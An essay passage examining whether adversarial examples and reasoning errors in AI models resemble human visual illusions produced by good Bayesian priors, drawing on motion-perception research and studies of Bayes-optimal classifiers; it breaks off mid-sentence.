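# Are adversarial vulnerabilities in capable models the price of good priors?

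## The question and its terms

A visual illusion is a scene that people reliably see wrongly. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model misread it, although people see no relevant difference. Many vision scientists think illusions arise because the eyes provide incomplete evidence and the brain fills the gap with expectations about the world, which are usually right but fail in rare scenes. It is an open question whether adversarial examples, and some persistent reasoning errors in language models, have the same origin. If they do, developers could not train these errors away without making the model worse at something else.

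The illusion most relevant to the question concerns speed. When two patterns of light and dark stripes drift across a screen equally fast, people see the fainter one as moving more slowly. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, traced this to the reasonable expectation that slow motion is more common than fast motion.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Google's image classifier GoogLeNet recognized the panda in the original but labeled the altered version "gibbon" with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported the effect a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Far more capable models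 still make such errors. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a small model that processes both images and text mistakes a military tank for an ambulance after a change to the image that people cannot see.

When stripes are faint, viewers have little visual evidence, so their expectations can determine what they see. The panda photograph is clear, though, and a person looking at it has nothing to fill in. Anyone who explains both errors the same way therefore has to say what the network was unsure about.

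### Priors, biases and attacks

Vision scientists use probabilities to define good guesswork precisely. Geisler and Kersten (2002) point out in *Illusions, perception and Bayes* that the same elliptical image on the retina can come from an ellipse facing the viewer or a circle tilted away in depth, so the viewer cannot tell from the image alone which one is there.

The *prior* is what a system expects before it sees the evidence, in the form of a probability for each possible state of the world. To pick numbers for illustration, let it be 0.9 for a circle and 0.1 for an ellipse, since plates, coins and wheels are common. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed evidence is under each possible state. Let it be 0.2 for the circle, which has to lean at just the right angle, and 0.6 for the ellipse, which only has to face the viewer. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities that results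 when Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) / P(evidence)

Here the products are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the circle and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the ellipse. Dividing each by their sum gives a posterior of 0.75 for the circle and 0.25 for the ellipse. The circle is more probable even though the evidence favoured the ellipse three to one, because the prior favoured the circle nine to one.

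An *ideal observer* is a model that makes the best possible estimate from given evidence and a given prior. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, define "best" using Bayes decision theory: each kind of error is assigned a loss, and the best rule is the one with the lowest expected loss. If all errors have the same loss, the ideal observer chooses the state with the highest posterior, in this case the circle. If mistaking an ellipse for a circle had more than three times the loss of the opposite mistake, the observer would choose the ellipse, even though the posterior was the same.

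A system that learns its rules from data needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) credits the formal definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a learner without such a preference can only memorize its training data.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. A learner must find a rule that sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. Most people would say 0, because "leave the number as it is" is the obvious rule. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with counting that starts again at 0 after 18, also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. In total,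 19¹⁶ rules fit, about 288 quintillion, and they split evenly over the nineteen possible answers. The data therefore give no reason to prefer 0 over 9, and any preference comes from the learner's bias.

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, by a search for the worst change, so that a model errs where people see no relevant difference. The search distinguishes these inputs from pictures that are merely blurred or noisy. Goodfellow and colleagues work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then move all the values by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. The definition refers to what people see because some changes alter the right answer. If someone adds strokes to a handwritten 3 until it reads as an 8, a model that classifies it as an 8 is correct.

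*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount. If a model names 95 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attacker finds permitted changes that fool it on 60 of those 95, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 35%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a common limit for small colour images as 8/255 of the full brightness range for each colour value. They caution that a better attack may still lower any robust accuracy figure, because testers can't try every permitted change and instead run a set of strong attack programs and count the pictures that survive.

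### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for calling adversarial vulnerability the price of good priors runs as follows:

1. Many human illusions are errors that an optimal observer would make.
2. A network's inductive bias plays the part that a prior plays in such an observer.
3. Adversarial examples and persistent reasoning errors are errors of that kind: a generally sound expectation meets an input that breaks it.
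4. Nobody can remove these errors without causing a loss elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, every capable model will have such weak points, and developers can at most choose where to put them. But any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true.

The first premise comes from vision science. Geisler and Kersten describe motion illusions as "optimal adaptations rather than mistakes", and Weiss and colleagues likewise argue that many of them do not result from sloppy computation. The premise is limited to "many" illusions, which is enough for the argument.

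In support of the second, Ebtekar and colleagues treat a Bayesian prior as an inductive bias that a statistician writes down at the start. They also stress that every learner has one, because by the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner that beats chance in some environments must do worse than chance in others. Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but researchers can construct one. They repeatedly set the network's parameters at random, before any training, and record how often each input-output rule turns up. Those frequencies are a prior over rules. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses such a construction by Mingard and colleagues. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that, from a Bayesian perspective, the prior over rules governs how a model generalizes.

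The word "prior" tends to hide a gap in the argument. In the stripe illusion, the prior is an expectation about how fast things usually move, while in the network it is a bias that affects which function from pictures to labels is learned. A bias toward simple functions is not in itself an expectation about pandas. The argument needs a further reason to think that a function learned under this bias will treat an odd image the way an ideal observer treats a faint one, by relying on what is usually true.

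The third premise groups reasoning errors with adversarial images, which are rather different. The reasoning errors fit it easily. They arise on *prior-conflicting inputs*, where the correct answer differs from the one that past experience makes most likely. An example is a famous riddle with one fact changed so that the usual answer is wrong. A language model that still gives the usual answer has relied on an expectation that is easy to name and works well on most riddles. It is much harder to name a sound expectation that would lead an image classifier to label an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon.

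Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare adversarial examples to human perceptual illusions. They say that illusions exploit mechanisms that usually make perception more accurate but fail on unnatural input, and that adversarial changes may work the same way, by pushing an image outside the range of natural ones. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) rejects the comparison on the grounds that no known illusion meets the definition of an adversarial example, because an illusion depends on a very particular figure, while an attacker can start from any image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes illusions as a small drawback of the visual system's ability to cope with a great many distortions, which applies the question's idea of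 a "price" to people, but still holds that adversarial examples are very different in nature.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition for an ideal observer, which has no slack, but a trained network may have plenty. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues already suspected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, but they thought better training methods might eventually avoid it.

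### Two tests for a price

An error counts as the *price of a prior* if an ideal observer with the same prior and the same evidence would also make it, and if removing it would raise total error on ordinary inputs.

The ellipse passes both. If 900 of 1,000 scenes contain a circle and 100 contain an ellipse, then on the numbers above, the ambiguous image comes from a circle 180 times and from an ellipse 60 times. An ideal observer says "circle" all 240 times and is wrong 60 times. It cannot correct just those 60, because the evidence is identical every time. Always saying "ellipse" instead would make it wrong 180 times.

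The tests give the same result for an ideal observer, ties aside, because its total error is already as low as it can be. They can give different results for a network. Suppose a network makes an error that no ideal observer would make, and the only known fix lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. That drop comes from the network's own limits or its training, so a measured drop in accuracy is not enough to show that an error is the price of a good prior.

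The phrase "ordinary inputs" also matters, because an attacker does not pick scenes at the usual rates. Once ellipses make up more than a quarter of all scenes, "ellipse" becomes the better answer to the ambiguous image, and an observer that keeps its old prior is miscalibrated. Relying on that prior can therefore be a mistake against an attacker even if the errors it causes are an acceptable tradeoff in everyday use.

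The ideal-observer test is hard to apply to photographs because it requires the true probabilities. Yuille and Kersten note that ideal observers typically rest on simple, unrealistic models of how images arise, because the calculation was possible only with such models. A well-trained network can serve as an approximate ideal observer, but someone may always build a better one. Researchers who want a clear answer therefore have to use artificial data whose probabilities they set themselves.

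### Three strengths of "unavoidable"

The fourth premise has a strong, a middling and a weak reading, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

- *Unavoidable for any system with limited evidence.* The ambiguous ellipse is like this. More training or a faster computer would not help, because the image does not contain the answer.
- *Unavoidable for any system with given data and computing power.* The learner that saw three numbers and guessed "leave the number as it is" will be wrong if the longer rule is the true one. Any fourth observation would have exposed the difference, since the two rules agree only at 4, 8 and 11.
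- *Unavoidable for present training methods only.* Goodfellow and colleagues remark that standard training never specifies that a network should resist adversarial changes. A network may then be fragile simply because nobody asked for anything else.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give a finer list of possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes an impossible amount of computation, or researchers "just have not found the right algorithm yet". The nonexistence of a robust classifier fits roughly with the strong reading, the limits on data and computation with the middling one, and the missing algorithm with the weak one.

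Only some of these would make an error the price of a prior. An ideal observer is limited by the evidence it gets, including the number of training examples, so errors caused by too little evidence or too few examples can pass the ideal-observer test. But it has unlimited computation, so an error that arises only because the right calculation would take too long fails the test, even if the error is permanent in practice. An error that a better training method would remove without making anything else worse also fails.

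### Rival explanations

There are three other explanations of adversarial examples besides the one from priors. The first is faulty learning. Goodfellow and colleagues write of "blind spots in our training algorithms", and Yuille and Kersten blame datasets too small to represent the complexity of natural images. The second is that the data contain brittle patterns, which do predict the right label but which a tiny change can reverse. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests on this basis that vulnerability "might not be so undesirable, after all". The third is high-dimensional geometry. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and minute changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the output. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) pursue this idea for networks with random weights in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.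 Salvatore and colleagues, who favour a geometric account of their own, report that the field has reached no consensus. The explanations are also compatible with one another. If brittle patterns help a model classify ordinary pictures, giving them up makes it less accurate, and the explanation from the data starts to look like a version of the fourth premise.

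## How good inference produces visual illusions

In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as "unconscious inference". As Weiss and colleagues paraphrase his view, people see their best guess about the world, given the signals from their senses and their past experience. A century later the British psychologist Richard Gregory compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses and studied illusions to find the assumptions behind them.

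The first premise, that many illusions are errors an optimal observer would make, requires more than this, because a best guess can still be a bad one. People's expectations must also be roughly right about the world, and people must rely on them about as much as the quality of the evidence warrants. Moving patterns are the best test, because researchers have worked out the mathematics and can compare it with decades of measured illusions.

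### Why a moving edge is ambiguous

When a long diagonal rod is seen through a small round hole, with neither end visible, sliding the rod along its own length doesn't change the view. An observer can therefore detect only motion at right angles to the rod, and can't tell how much it is also sliding. Vision scientists call this the aperture problem. It matters because motion analysis in the brain starts with cells that each respond to a small patch of the scene.

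On a graph of horizontal against vertical velocity, all the velocities consistent with one edge's motion lie on a straight line. A second edge at another angle has its own line, and if both edges belong to the same object, its true velocity is where the lines cross. But in some displays, people see something closer to the average of the two motions perpendicular to the edges. Earlier researchers had proposed different rules for different cases: find where the lines cross, take the average, or follow a distinctive feature such as a corner. Weiss and colleagues objected that a complicated enough mixture of rules can fit any experiment but has little power to predict the next one.

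They replaced the rules with a single calculation that rests on three assumptions. A moving point keeps its brightness, so any change in the image comes from motion. The noise in measurements of that change follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. And slow motion is more common than fast motion, so the prior over velocities is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σₚ.

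Because of the noise, velocities slightly off an edge's line could also have produced the measurements, and the line becomes a blurry band. The band is wider at low contrast, where the same noise is larger in relation to a weaker signal. The ideal observer multiplies the bands from every part of the image by the prior and takes the peak of the result as its estimate. For motion along a single dimension, this gives

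v* = −Σ IₓIₜ / (Σ Iₓ² + σ²/σₚ²)

Here Iₓ is how steeply brightness changes from place to place, Iₜ is how fast it changes over time at a fixed place, and the sums run over the whole image. In two dimensions the fraction becomes a matrix equation, with the same extra term σ²/σₚ² added in two places. The ratio of σ to σₚ is the model's only free parameter. If this ratio were zero, the observer would rely on the measurements alone.

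The stripe illusion follows from the arithmetic. Halving the contrast halves both Iₓ and Iₜ, so each sum falls to a quarter, while σ²/σₚ² stays the same. Suppose a pattern moves at 10 units per second, the sum of Iₓ² is 4, the sum of IₓIₜ is −40, and σ²/σₚ² is 1. The estimated speed is 40/(4 + 1) = 8. At half the contrast it is 10/(1 + 1) = 5, although the pattern's speed hasn't changed. Weiss and colleagues mention that drivers tend to speed up in fog, perhaps because the low-contrast scenery seems to go by more slowly.

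### What the prior gains and what it costs

We can use invented numbers to calculate whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. Suppose objects move left or right with velocities that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in each measured velocity also has a standard deviation of 10. *Slow and Smooth* (Weiss and Adelson, 1998) gives the rule for combining Gaussian sources of information, which is to weight each by one divided by its variance. The prior, centered on 0, and the measurement both have a variance of 100, so they get equal weight and the best estimate is half the measurement.

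An observer who took every measurement at face value would have a mean squared error of 100, the variance of the noise. Halving the measurements reduces this to 50. The improvement varies greatly with the object's true velocity, though. At a true velocity of v, halving introduces a systematic error of v/2 and leaves a quarter of the noise variance, so the expected squared error is v²/4 + 25.

| True speed | Squared error, measurement at face value | Squared error, measurement halved |
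|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 17.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 100 | 250 |

In this example, the prior makes estimates less accurate for objects faster than about 17, which make up about 8% of all objects.

The observer cannot make an exception for fast objects, because it has only the noisy measurement and does not know which objects are fast. It could rely less on the prior for every object. If it kept three quarters of each measurement, it would underestimate fast objects by a quarter instead of a half, but its mean squared error over all objects would rise from 50 to 62.5. The error on fast objects therefore meets both conditions for the price of a prior: an ideal observer makes it, and removing it raises the overall error.

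With the same prior, raising the contrast fourfold reduces the noise in the measured velocity from 10 to 2.5, and the best estimate keeps 100/(100 + 6.25), or 94%, of the measurement. An object moving at 10 then appears to move at 9.4 on average, compared with 5 for the faint object, so the illusion nearly disappears.

A prior reduces average error only if it is roughly right. If the real velocities had a standard deviation of 20, an observer who kept halving its measurements would have a mean squared error of 125, and would do better without a prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005) state the same condition in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, where they say that combining measurements with prior knowledge improves estimates on average if the knowledge is valid.

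### The rhombus and other moving patterns

The prior affects perceived direction as well as speed. When a thin, faint rhombus moves horizontally, people see it drift diagonally. They see it move horizontally if it has higher contrast or a fatter shape. The sides of a thin rhombus run in nearly the same direction, so their bands on the velocity graph overlap along a long stretch. Many velocities there fit a faint image almost equally well, and the prior gives a higher probability to the slower ones, which are diagonal. The bands of a fat rhombus cross at a wide angle and overlap only in a small region, so the prior has little effect on the perceived direction.

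Weiss and colleagues tested this on three people. Each saw 100 presentations of faint rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat, and marked the perceived direction with a computer mouse. As the shape widened, the perceived direction turned gradually from diagonal toward horizontal, and the equation fitted the answers closely. The researchers had adjusted the free parameter by hand to get that fit, but the predicted pattern kept its shape when they varied the parameter over a hundredfold range. No value makes the model predict that a thin rhombus is easier to judge correctly than a fat one, or a faint rhombus easier than a high-contrast one, so the model would have failed if people had shown the opposite pattern.

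The same equation accounts for several results that other laboratories had already published:

- *Plaids of unequal contrast.* Two overlapping sets of stripes look like a single moving plaid. People see it move too much in the direction of the higher-contrast stripes, and the error shrinks as the total contrast goes up.
- *Plaids with an awkward true direction.* When the true direction lay between the right-angle motions of the two sets of stripes, a person judged it about correctly. When it lay outside them, the same person was off by about 55 degrees, although the stripes were 22.3 degrees apart in both cases.
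- *Faint slanted lines.* At low contrast, people who watched such lines move downward mostly reported upward motion, and so scored far below chance. Upward was the right-angle direction, which is also the slowest motion that fits the lines.

The original experimenters had explained each of the last two results with a separate pair of mechanisms. A single prior for slow speeds replaces all of them. In their earlier paper, Weiss and Adelson extended the prior to favour "slow and smooth" motions, where "smooth" means that neighbouring points tend to move alike. This let them explain why a nearly circular ellipse seems to wobble like jelly as it rotates, while a narrow one looks rigid.

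The evidence for this model has some weaknesses. Weiss and colleagues kept the free parameter constant within each experiment but set it again for the next one. They argue that this is justified because observers differ, and suggest testing whether people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint stripes also misjudge the direction of plaids more than others do. The simple model also gets the size of the speed illusion wrong. People's judgments depend almost entirely on the ratio between the two contrasts, while the model's predictions also depend on how high the contrasts are. When another team measured how each person responds to contrast and put those values into the model, its predictions generally agreed with the data.

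A later mismatch between model and data was harder to fix. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, had six people compare drifting stripes at contrasts of 3%, 15% and 95% over five days. As speed increased, the illusion weakened among the fainter stripes but grew among the stronger ones. A model with one prior for all contrasts cannot produce both trends, because the prior's dependence on speed is the same in each case. The researchers saw no good reason to give their model a different prior for each contrast, so they combined it with a description of how speed-sensitive cells respond, which improved the fit. Some of the illusion may therefore come from how cells encode speed rather than from expectation.

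### Light, faces and shapes

Vision scientists can also name the expectations behind illusions that don't involve motion, and *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) reviews a number of them. For example, people see a shaded disc that is bright at the top as a bump and one that is bright at the bottom as a dimple. Turning the page upside down reverses what they see. Either shape fits the image of each disc equally well, and people choose between them by assuming that light comes from above.

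*Where is the light?* (2009) describes a way to recover a person's whole prior over the direction of light from their judgments. The prior gives every possible direction some probability and usually peaks above and slightly to the left, but the details differ from person to person. People live under much the same sun, so their priors can't all be exactly right. The premise can only be that they are good approximations.

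The hollow-face illusion is a more extreme case. The inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that sticks out toward the viewer, even under good light and with both eyes open. In Bayesian terms, the expectation that faces bulge outward must be strong enough to override good evidence. If the evidence favours a hollow shape by 100 to 1, but experience favours a normal face by 10,000 to 1, the posterior still favours the normal face by 100 to 1. With the stripes, a mild prior decides because the evidence is weak, but the mask shows that a nearly certain prior can decide even when the evidence is good. If priors explain adversarial images, they would have to work as they do with the mask, since the altered panda photograph is clear.

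A skeptic can fairly object that these numbers are made up, since nobody has counted faces and masks to calculate how large the illusion should be. The expectations about light and faces are plausible and their direction is right, but that doesn't show that people weight them optimally.

### Fitting a prior after the fact

This complaint applies to much of the field. Weiss and colleagues admit they had "no direct evidence" for their prior or for their model of the noise. They chose a bell curve centred on zero and defended it by how much it explained. A modeller with enough freedom to choose the prior could perhaps make almost any error look rational.

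We cannot infer both the slope of the prior and the variance of the measurement from average errors alone. In the model that Sotiropoulos and colleagues used, the average error in perceived speed is a × σ², where a is the slope of the logarithm of the prior and σ² is the variance of the measurement. An underestimate of 2 could come from a slope of −0.5 and a variance of 4, or from a slope of −2 and a variance of 1.

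In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love developed such worries into a general critique of Bayesian models of the mind, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries. Their reply to the commentators, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (Jones and Love, 2011), criticizes what they call "Bayesian Fundamentalism", which explains behaviour as rational and neglects the psychological mechanisms behind it. They recommend combining the two kinds of explanation. One commentary, *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), broadens the charge, arguing that researchers of many schools tend to describe human judgments as optimal only once they know the data. Bowers and Davis published a similar critique the following year.

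Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, reply that nobody holds the view under attack. They say Bayesian researchers already study mechanisms, measure the environment where they can, and compare rival models. Another commentary, *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011), also rejects this part of the critique, but it accepts some of the criticisms and argues that Bayesian models should meet the same empirical standards as any others. That seems right, and for the premise at issue here it means measuring a prior independently of the illusion it is supposed to explain.

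Stocker and Simoncelli separated the prior from the noise by using how much a person's answers vary from trial to trial. They estimated σ² from this variation, then used the average error to find the slope of the log prior. In the two people whose results they report, the prior favoured slow speeds but fell off roughly as speed to the power −1.4, which leaves much more probability for fast motion than a bell curve does. With the bell curve in the worked example, the slope of the log prior gets steeper in proportion to speed, so errors are largest for the fastest objects. The recovered prior has a slope of −1.4 divided by the speed, so for a given amount of noise it has less effect the faster an object goes. People's slow-speed prior seems to cause smaller errors than the 2002 model implied.

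But the priors that researchers recovered in this way varied a good deal between people, which might mean that the models were fitting noise. Zhang and Stocker (2022), in *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons*, addressed this by adding a constraint called efficient coding, which assumes that the brain has limited capacity and devotes more of it to common values than to rare ones. The precision with which cells represent a speed should then be proportional to its prior probability. A modeller who accepts this can't choose the prior and the noise separately, because one determines the other.

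Zhang and Stocker fitted the constrained model to people's judgments of which of two striped patterns moved faster. The recovered priors were much more consistent from person to person than before. They then used recordings from 480 cells in a motion-sensitive area of the macaque brain to calculate how precisely the cells together represent each speed. This curve closely matched the prior from the human judgments and predicted held-out judgments equally well. The theory also explains the familiar finding that the smallest difference in speed people can detect is roughly proportional to speed over much of the range, as it should be if the prior is proportional to 1/speed.

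The cell recordings make it much harder to dismiss the slow-speed prior as a modelling convenience, but they don't show whether the prior is accurate. Testing that would require measuring how fast images really move across the retina. Seriès and Seitz explain that this is difficult because the speed depends on movements of the body, head and eyes as well as on the scene.

People judging the orientation of blurry or uncertain lines err toward horizontal and vertical. Researchers inferred the prior behind these errors and compared it with the distribution of edge orientations in a collection of photographs, where horizontal and vertical edges predominate. The two distributions matched. The evidence about motion is indirect. When people move forward, the scenery at the edge of their view streams outward, so someone with accurate expectations should assume outward motion there. Seriès and Seitz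 report that stationary objects at the edge of view often seem to drift outward, and that objects moving inward at up to 7 degrees of visual angle per second can look still.

### Retraining human expectations

If experience shapes these priors, unusual experience should change them and shift the illusions in a predictable direction. As in the earlier example, people who judge the slant of ellipses tend to see them as tilted circles. In an experiment that Seriès and Seitz describe, this tendency weakened after people had seen many ellipses of random shapes. They came to rely less on the outline and more on the difference between their two eyes' views. An ideal observer would do the same after learning that circles are less common than it had assumed.

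Some expectations form within minutes. Chalk, Seitz and Seriès (2010) showed people faint clouds of moving dots in which two directions appeared more often than the rest. Participants soon judged other directions to be closer to the two frequent ones than they really were. On some trials the screen was blank, and participants who reported seeing dots tended to say they were moving in one of the frequent directions. Most participants were unaware that some directions were more common.

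The prior for slow speeds presumably reflects a lifetime of experience, but it too can change. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment in which two groups watched fields of faint parallel lines for five days and reported which of two directions the lines moved in. At the start, both groups saw motion at right angles to the lines too often, as the slow-speed prior predicts. One group trained on lines moving at 4 degrees per second and kept the illusion. The other trained at 8 degrees per second, without feedback, and its illusion shrank day by day. After three days it had reversed. In tests at the slower speed, these people now saw oblique motion too often, as if they expected things to move fast.

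Training removed the old illusion, but people who adapted to a fast environment then misjudged slow patterns in the opposite way. An observer that depends on expectations will make some errors whenever the evidence is poor, and changing those expectations changes which scenes it gets wrong.

It is less certain how deep such retraining goes. In his doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and influence of expectations about visual speed* (2016), Sotiropoulos found that the changed prior lasted at least a week and carried over to lines at other angles. But his results also suggest that people may go back to a default prior when the display is different enough. He also compared keen video gamers, who see a lot of fast motion, with non-players, and found that their priors depended more on gender than on gaming. The 2014 experiment with stripes included four times as many fast trials as slow ones, partly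 to test whether the prior would shift, but there was no consistent change.

The assumption about light has a similar record. Seriès and Seitz recount that chickens raised in cages lit from below interpreted shading the same way as other chickens, which led the experimenter to conclude that the assumption is innate. Humans were more flexible. When people touched shaded objects whose real shape implied a light source 30 degrees away from where each person assumed it to be, the assumption shifted in that direction. Later experiments produced the same effect with visual feedback alone. This does not settle where the assumption comes from. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* warns against confusing whether people can change an expectation with whether it is innate.

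Some people get this kind of training at work. Surveyors at Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, study aerial photographs with north at the top. The British sun shines mostly from the south, so the landscape appears lit from the bottom of the page. In *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024) had six surveyors and six novices tell hedges from ditches in 10,000 very noisy images. The surveyors were less inclined to assume light from above. They also made more use of the depth cues from having two eyes, so part of their advantage was unrelated to lighting. Both groups were small.

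Differences between cultures would also suggest that experience shapes illusions, but the known differences in assumed lighting are small. *The light-from-above prior is intact in autistic children* used a task that had earlier detected subtle differences between people who read in different directions. It found that the children assumed, on average, a light source about 13 degrees to the left of straight overhead, with no significant difference between autistic and other children. Reading habits may shift the assumed light slightly to one side, but that shift is far smaller than the one needed to make people in one culture see bumps where others see dimples.

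### Illusions that go against expectation

In the size-weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and judge the smaller one to be heavier. Larger things usually weigh more, so relying on that expectation should make the larger object feel heavier. Illusions of this kind seem to directly contradict the idea that good inference produces illusions, and some researchers call them "anti-Bayesian".

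*Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) summarizes how people's estimates are biased across several perceptual tasks. When the stimulus is poor, such as a low-contrast image, estimates move toward the expected value. When the uncertainty arises inside the observer, for instance because they saw the stimulus only briefly or had to remember it, estimates often move away from the expected value. Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker explained the second pattern in 2015 by combining Bayesian inference with efficient coding.

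A simplified example illustrates their explanation. Lines close to vertical are common, so the brain represents small tilts finely and large tilts coarsely. Suppose three neighbouring marks on its internal scale stand for tilts of 0, 10 and 40 degrees, spaced so that each is equally likely in advance. A line tilted by 10 degrees appears, and the internal signal lands on the middle mark. Noise could have moved the signal by one mark either way, so the observer gives the middle mark a probability of 50% and its two neighbours 25% each. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 15 degrees. This estimate is farther from vertical than the signal suggested, even though the observer knows that lines near vertical are the most common, because the scale is coarser for larger tilts and the uncertainty therefore extends farther in that direction.

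If the image is blurry, the noise in degrees is the same on both sides, so there is no stretching and the familiar shift toward the expected value returns. The same theory therefore predicts both patterns and when each should occur. Jeon and colleagues trained a neural network that reproduces both patterns without a hand-specified prior.

This supports a version of the premise, but only with a broader definition of "optimal". The error comes from a sound prior combined with a limited number of cells. An ideal observer makes it only if the noisy internal signal, rather than the image, counts as the evidence. An observer with more cells would make a smaller error with the same prior. The result also depends on the loss, since an observer that reported the most probable mark instead of the average would say 10 degrees and show no error here. Jeon and colleagues list the size-weight illusion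 among the errors that move away from expectation, but the calculation concerns a single quantity such as tilt. Judging weight involves an expectation that changes with every object's size, so the explanation needs further assumptions before it covers this illusion, the best-known anti-Bayesian one.

Other human errors do not look optimal under any obvious definition. In a 2018 review, Rahnev and Denison collected many perceptual tasks in which people do worse than an optimal observer, and urged researchers to focus less on whether behaviour is optimal and more on describing what observers do. Seriès and Seitz report a clear example, in which people watched clouds of red or green dots. Dots of one colour moved in all directions equally often, while dots of the other colour moved most often in two directions. An ideal observer would learn a separate expectation for each colour. The participants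 combined the two into one expectation and applied it to both colours, so they misjudged the dots that moved in all directions equally often.

In a second version of the experiment, the two colours favoured different directions, and some participants did learn separate expectations. Seriès and Seitz suggest that people do not always do this because learning a new prior may be demanding for the brain, or because they start from a reasonable assumption that similar objects behave alike. If the second suggestion is right, the error is still a consequence of a good prior, but a more general one. A better learner with the same evidence would avoid the error if the first is right.

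## Whether an ideal classifier would have adversarial examples

Weiss and colleagues (2002) could show that misjudging the motion of a faint rhombus is an optimal error because they could write down the ideal observer for moving patterns. The same test for adversarial examples requires a *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the classifier with the lowest possible error rate on a known distribution of data. Nobody can compute one for real photographs, so Weiss and Eitan Richardson generated realistic images from distributions they knew exactly. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2021), they measured how easily an attacker could fool the optimal classifier for these images.

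### Images with known probabilities

They started with real images: celebrity portraits from a public collection called CelebA, and handwritten digits from a standard set called MNIST. For each task they divided the images into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, and fitted a statistical model to each class. The model consists of many Gaussian clouds, each shaped like a thin sheet. An image from one sheet has the form

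x = μ + Az + η

Here μ is the sheet's average image, and z is a list of random numbers, ten for faces and six for digits. The matrix A turns those numbers into coordinated changes to the pixels, and η is a little independent noise in every pixel, with standard deviation σ. The images vary a lot along the sheet but hardly at all perpendicular to it.

Richardson and Weiss then replaced the real images with new ones drawn from the fitted models. They could use the models' formulas to calculate p₁(x) and p₂(x), the probability densities of any image x under the two classes. The classes were equally common, so the Bayes-optimal classifier picks class 1 if p₁(x) > p₂(x) and class 2 otherwise. They built 12 such tasks with faces and 3 with digits, and the optimal classifier was right nearly every time.

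### When the best classifier is fragile

Whether this classifier resists attack depends on how the two classes vary. In the simplest case, each class is a round cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the centres differ by a vector d. The best boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. Noise moves a point toward or away from that surface by about σ, however many pixels the image has. So if σ is much smaller than ‖d‖, the distance between the centres, the optimal classifier withstands changes of up to about ‖d‖/2 for almost all points.

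A similar result holds for the sheets. Suppose all of them have the same noise σ and spread equally widely along their own directions (the matrices A have the same singular values). Let d now be the shortest distance between a sheet of one class and a sheet of the other. As σ shrinks toward zero, the optimal classifier withstands almost any change smaller than d/2, because it picks the nearest sheet. An image starts almost on its own sheet and at least about d from any sheet of the other class. After a change of size δ, it is at most about δ from its own sheet and at least about d − δ from the other class, so the answer can't flip until δ reaches about d/2.

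Mismatched variances reverse the result. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of class 1 in the direction in which it varies least. If σ₁ shrinks toward zero while class 2 keeps some variation in every direction, almost every point in class 1 ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. The number of dimensions does not appear in any of these theorems, so one dimension is enough to show this effect.

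Suppose two equally common classes both centre on 0, but class 1 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and class 2 has a standard deviation of 1. Near 0, class 1 is about 100 times as probable, because all its members crowd together there. Its density falls so steeply that class 2 soon overtakes it. The two densities are equal where

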